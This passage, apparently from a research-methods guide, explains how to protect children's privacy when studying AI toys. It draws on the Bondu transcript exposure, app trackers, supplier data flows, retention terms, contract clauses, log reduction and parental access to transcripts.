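9. Encrypt the original scans and store them apart from the edited copies, with the key to the codes in a third place. Delete the scans on a fixed date, once the team has finished checking the copies.
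10. Use different codes for the published drawings and transcripts unless other researchers need to match them. Never publish the recorded explanation as an attachment to the picture.

The file for a tablet drawing may contain the time of every movement, so a research team also needs to decide whether to publish that timing. The full record is useful for studying how children plan a picture, but a study of the finished picture does not need it. Google removed the timing from the simplified files of Quick, Draw!, its large public collection of sketches, and rescaled every drawing to the same size, according to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A museum team could do the same and, for timing, publish only the total for each drawing, rounded to the nearest few seconds. It could share the detailed strokes only with researchers who explain why they need them.

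## Conversation logs from AI toys

In January 2026, anyone with a Google account could read almost every conversation that children had had with Bondu, a talking plush toy for ages three to nine. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) traces the discovery to a neighbour who had ordered two of the toys and wanted to know whether they were safe. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, asked his friend Joel Margolis to help, and Margolis found a way to access the conversations after about half an hour.

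### What the Bondu records contained

Margolis had noticed an unfamiliar web address in the technical information that Bondu's site sends to browsers. The page at that address had a single button, "Login with Google". It looked like a page for parents, but the button opened the control panel that Bondu's staff used.

The panel contained transcripts of tens of thousands of sessions. In a February letter to the company, Senator Hassan (2026) puts the number above 50,000, citing WIRED. Each profile listed the child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of relatives, the parents' goals for the child, and what the child called the toy. The panel also showed each toy's location, estimated from its internet address, and whether it was awake. The two men could have restarted the toys or changed their software. A second flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number.

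Margolis emailed Bondu's support team on the afternoon of January 10, then reached the chief executive through LinkedIn. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake, since Hassan's letter dates the discovery to 2026.) Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report and fixed both flaws by the next day. The company checked its access logs and told the researchers that nobody else had got in, and Hassan asked it to explain how it knew.

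A stranger who knows a girl's name, her grandfather's name and what she calls her toy can easily pass for a family friend. Hassan's letter quotes one researcher's warning that such details could help someone lure a child into danger. It also mentions identity thieves, who may open accounts in a child's name without her finding out until she is an adult.

Some of Bondu's public statements do not match what the researchers found. Bondu promised on its website that only core team members who needed personal data could see it, but Thacker writes that the whole team shared customer support and therefore had access. Bondu's *Privacy Policy* (2025) stated that the company did not keep audio after converting it to text, but Thacker reports that it stored recordings and deleted them automatically after a set period. Bondu repeated in March 2026 that it retains no voice recordings. It may have changed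 its practice by then, but parents and researchers have no way to check.

A larger exposure followed in October. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot.

### Trackers in toy apps

Most AI toys need a companion app on a parent's phone, which can also collect data. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (2026) describes a June study in which Cybernews, a security news site, examined ten Android apps for AI toys and robots. All ten requested access to the phone's precise location, six to the microphone and five to the camera. Seven contained trackers, software from other companies that reports how people use an app.

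These findings are less alarming than they sound. The apps need location access to find the toy by Bluetooth, and most of the trackers only reported crashes or usage statistics. But two apps had advertising and profiling trackers, and the app for a robot called Loona also had a location tracker. The study counted what the apps could do, not what they sent. Several of the products, such as Sphero and a LEGO education set, mainly teach programming. A research team can avoid most of the privacy problem by lending each family a phone with only the app on it.

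### The path of one spoken sentence

Suppose a five-year-old called Nora says to her toy, "Can dinosaurs swim? Grandpa's taking me to the pool on Saturday." Curio, a Silicon Valley company that makes AI plush toys, explains how its products handle a sentence like this:

1. Nora shakes the toy or presses its button, and the microphone switches on. It stays on until someone turns it off or the toy has been inactive for ten minutes.
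2. The toy encrypts the audio and sends it over the family's wifi to Curio's servers.
3. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text.
4. A language model receives the text and writes a reply. Parents can add instructions, for example to talk more about dinosaurs.
5. Other software turns the reply into speech, and the toy plays it.
6. The server saves a transcript, which a parent can read in the app.

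Encryption protects what a child says while it travels to the server, but it does not help if the company leaves the transcript open to outsiders, as Bondu did.

Several companies may hold a copy of the sentence or part of it:

- **Curio's toys.** In a separate guide for parents, Curio names two suppliers, Microsoft's Azure service and Kids Web Services, which checks parents' consent and belongs to Epic Games. Spielwarenmesse, a German toy fair, reports in its magazine that the language model comes from OpenAI and runs on Microsoft's servers. A column in the Oman Observer adds Perplexity AI, which it found in Curio's privacy policy.
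- **Bondu.** The company's policy lists suppliers for speech recognition, speech synthesis, cloud servers and databases, but only by type. It states that transcripts stay on its own cloud servers and do not go to OpenAI. Thacker, however, saw that the toy used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, and that the prompts included the child's profile and earlier conversations. Bondu cannot run GPT-5 on its own machines, although it could rent the model through Microsoft, which might explain the difference.
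- **BabyMilu.** In its privacy policy, BabyMilu (2026), the maker of another plush device, names OpenAI for the replies, ElevenLabs for the voice and Google Cloud for storage.

BabyMilu sends ElevenLabs only the text of the reply, never the user's recording. This only partly protects Nora's privacy, because the reply might repeat details she told the toy, as in "Have fun at the pool with Grandpa on Saturday!"

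### What the log adds to the recording

A recording of a young child talking to an AI toy might reveal only that she has a grandfather and plans for Saturday. The log also shows when she spoke. Over two months, those times would reveal when she goes to bed and which afternoons she spends at home. If the toy connects from a different internet address every other weekend, her parents probably live apart.

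Device identifiers link the toy to a parent's phone and, through the account, to an e-mail address and a payment card. The profile contains details missing from the conversation, such as a grandfather's name. According to Bondu's policy, a child or parent may also reveal religious beliefs, ethnic origin or health information just by talking.

Companies also draw conclusions about the child from her conversations. A log might record that Nora likes dinosaurs and has trouble counting. Common Sense Media assessed three AI toys, including Bondu and Curio's Grem, and warned that features meant to assess a child's development are often inaccurate. The transcript can also be wrong, because speech recognition makes many mistakes with young children. A toy may also mistake a father's voice for his daughter's, so the log could attribute his complaint about a neighbour to her. A friend who comes to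 play will also be recorded in Nora's log, although the friend's parents never consented.

### How researchers have studied AI toys

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* summarises one of the first studies of generative AI toys and children up to age five. The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing for the first time with Gabbo, a Curio toy. They then interviewed each child with a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

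Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it. The toy responded badly to feelings and pretend play. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and answered that it was "a happy little bot". When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's. Observing fourteen children is enough to show that such failures happen, but not how often they would happen at home after the novelty wears off.

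Many parents in the study worried about what the toy recorded and where the data went. The researchers struggled to find this out when choosing a toy, because many companies' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. The university's summary does not explain how the team handled its own videos or the toy's transcripts. Under Curio's standard terms, transcripts of the sessions would have stayed on its servers for 90 days unless somebody deleted them sooner.

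A study at home produces more data. In *ELLA* (2026), families kept a storytelling robot for eight days. The robot recorded audio and video during story sessions and logged each session's start time, end time and transcript. Parents kept a short daily diary, where they were also asked to explain why the child hadn't used the robot on a given day. Recording only story sessions captures much less of family life than a recorder that a child wears all day, but video can still show a messy kitchen or a brother getting dressed.

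A Finnish team limited what children would say to its robot. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a talking robot that uses ChatGPT to help preschoolers with language difficulties. The team assessed the data protection risks, then tested the robot with 13 children aged five and a half to six and a half. The game required no personal information, and if a child changed the subject, the model steered her back to the game. The team reports that the only personal data an outside company processed were the children's voices, which went temporarily to Microsoft's speech recognition service. But the model could steer a child back only after receiving the text of what she had said, including any personal details such as the name of her street.

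Researchers can also ask young people to donate existing conversations. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 of their conversations with characters on Character.AI, with parental consent and the young people's assent. The team removed identifying details by hand and showed eight short extracts to parents and experts in 26 interviews. Donors can leave out any chat they want to keep private. However, the team also offered the interviewees links to the full conversations, which reduced the donors' privacy. Even with names removed, someone who knows a donor might still identify them from a long conversation about their break-up.

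Children's ideas about AI toys suggest what researchers need to explain. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) held design sessions with children aged 6 to 11, who treated the toys as social beings but noticed and challenged their inconsistent behaviour and memory. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children made rules for toys they had imagined. The most common rule, in 41 of 71 cases, was that the toy should be polite, and 27 cases included a rule against hurting or upsetting people. A child who equates good behaviour with politeness may not wonder whether a polite toy passes on what she tells it.

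### Settings and contracts for a study

Before a team buys toys for a study of young children, it should check whether the companies behind them allow children to use them. da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, reports that the consumer group PIRG found more than 20 children's toys running on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's policies describe these models as unsuitable for children. The policy for BabyMilu, a plush toy, excludes anyone under 18 from using its services.

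The team needs both the toy maker and the AI company that supplies the model to promise not to train on the children's conversations. BabyMilu says that OpenAI does not train on what the device sends, but that BabyMilu may use the same conversations to train its own systems. In its March statement, Bondu rules out training on voices but does not mention transcripts. Curio says it does not train its models on conversations. The contract should cover recordings, transcripts and anything the company derives from them.

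OpenAI keeps BabyMilu's data for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days. Bondu's policy allows it to keep them until 12 months after a family closes its account, so if a research team did no more than close its accounts in June 2027, the children's words could stay on the server until June 2028. SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition for children, keeps recordings or deletes them immediately depending on its arrangement with the client, according to its *Privacy Policy*. A team using such a service should ask for immediate deletion, or for a limit of a few days if it needs to correct errors.

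**Study accounts.** If Nora used her family's account, the team could receive months of earlier conversations unrelated to the study. The university should register each toy under a code, with its own e-mail address and payment card, and leave the optional profile fields empty. It must still tell the company that the users are children, because the company has duties under COPPA. For a study at home, a mobile hotspot keeps the family's internet address out of the log. Each child also needs a new account. If a toy sends earlier conversations to the model, as Bondu's did, the second child to use it might hear about the first child's grandfather. Resetting the toy may not prevent this, because the conversations are stored on the server.

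**Deletion confirmed in writing.** An empty screen in the app shows only that the parent can no longer see the transcripts. Bondu's policy also lets the company refuse part of a deletion request if it needs the data for "legitimate business purposes", so a contract should remove that exception for study accounts. It could read:

> Within 14 days of our request, the company will delete all recordings, transcripts, profiles and logs from the listed accounts, and will have its suppliers do the same. It will confirm in writing what was deleted, from which systems and on what date, and when the last backup copies will expire.

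The contract should also limit which employees can open the transcripts, require the company to report a breach within a day or two, and keep these terms unchanged until the study ends. Bondu's policy allows changes after 30 days' notice, so its terms could change during a two-month study.

None of this would have prevented the Bondu exposure. The company had already promised secure authentication, and its site displayed safety certifications. A contract mainly gives a research team a quick warning and someone to hold responsible. If a small research group can't get a toy company to sign one, it can write its own application for an existing robot, as the Finnish team did, or run the speech recognition and the language model on university computers so that no outside company receives any data. Neither option works for studying how children respond to a particular commercial toy.

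### Reducing a log to what the study needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether five-year-olds ask a toy more questions in their second week with it than in their first. Here is what it would keep from Nora's log:

| Field | In the company's log | In the research file |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Nora Lind | Code 27 |
| Birth date | May 14, 2021 | Age 5 |
| Relatives | Sara (mother), Erik (grandfather) | Nothing |
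| Interests and parents' goals | Likes dinosaurs; practise counting | Nothing |
| Time of the remark | October 8, 2026, 6:42:07 pm | Week 1 |
| Length of the session | 11 minutes 20 seconds | Added to the total for week 1 |
| Device identifier and internet address | Both, in full | Nothing |
| Nora's words | "Can dinosaurs swim? Grandpa's taking me to the pool on Saturday." | One question, added to the total for week 1 |
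| The toy's reply | The full text | Nothing |

The file needs to include the total play time because a child who plays longer will probably ask more questions. If Nora asks 18 questions in 60 minutes in the first week and 20 in 40 minutes in the second, her total rises by only 11%, but her rate rises by 67%, from 0.3 to 0.5 questions a minute.

Someone has to check the question counts before the team deletes the transcripts, because the toy may have transcribed Nora's speech incorrectly or counted her mother's questions as hers. The team could keep the audio for two weeks, compare a sample of it with the transcripts and then delete both. After that, the team can't find out what the children asked about. If the topics might matter later, an assistant can assign each question to a broad one, such as animals or family, before the deletion.

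While the company holds the full log, someone with both that log and the research file could match Nora's 60 minutes to her account, so the file's short length does not make it anonymised data. Rounding the times makes matching harder, and deleting the company's copy makes it much harder still.

### Whether parents may read the conversations

Curio advertises "full visibility at all times" for parents, who can read every transcript in the app. This is easy to defend for a three-year-old, because she cannot judge whether the toy has told her something dangerous, and her parents can hardly supervise it without seeing its replies. The Cambridge researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family spaces where parents can monitor them. They also worry that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of an adult. A parent who reads "I'm sad" in a transcript can at least offer the comfort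 that the toy did not.

The column in the Oman Observer objects that children may think these conversations are private while their parents are in effect listening. It adds that adults can reshape the conversations, for instance by changing the toy's instructions. A boy who learns that his mother has read what he told his toy about her new boyfriend may stop confiding in the toy, and perhaps in her. Reading transcripts is also a poor substitute for talking to him, and Common Sense Media advises parents to rely on direct observation and conversation instead of the apps.

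It is unclear how much young children mind being recorded. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children’s Trust in Technology* (2026), Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman describe experiments in which they taught participants aged four and up how location trackers work. Children under about 11 showed no unease about somebody tracking another person's belongings, and they reacted similarly to a stranger looking at someone's photos online. By contrast, about a third of the Scottish pupils who answered a questionnaire about smart speakers would have been upset if people in their own home could hear everything they told the device. This may be because the Scottish pupils were thinking about their own words rather than someone else's belongings.

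Parents' access can also put a child at risk. If a child tells the toy that her father hits her, he may read the transcript before anyone else does and then delete it. Hassan asked Bondu whether it checks the data parents delete for evidence of a crime, and how it confirms that the account holder is the child's parent or guardian. After a separation, the parent who set up the account could use the transcripts to follow what happens in the other parent's home.

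A study account lets a research team decide who sees the transcripts, because the parents do not have the password. For children aged five or older, it is reasonable for parents to try the toy beforehand and not routinely receive transcripts afterwards. A researcher reads the conversations within a day or two and follows the study's child-protection plan if anything in them is worrying. The team should explain this to parents before they give permission. The team can't promise a child complete secrecy, because COPPA gives parents a right to see what a company has collected from their child. The researcher could tell the child: "I'll read what you and the toy say to each other. I won't normally show it to your mum or dad, but they can ask to see it. If I'm worried that you're not safe, I'll tell someone who can help."
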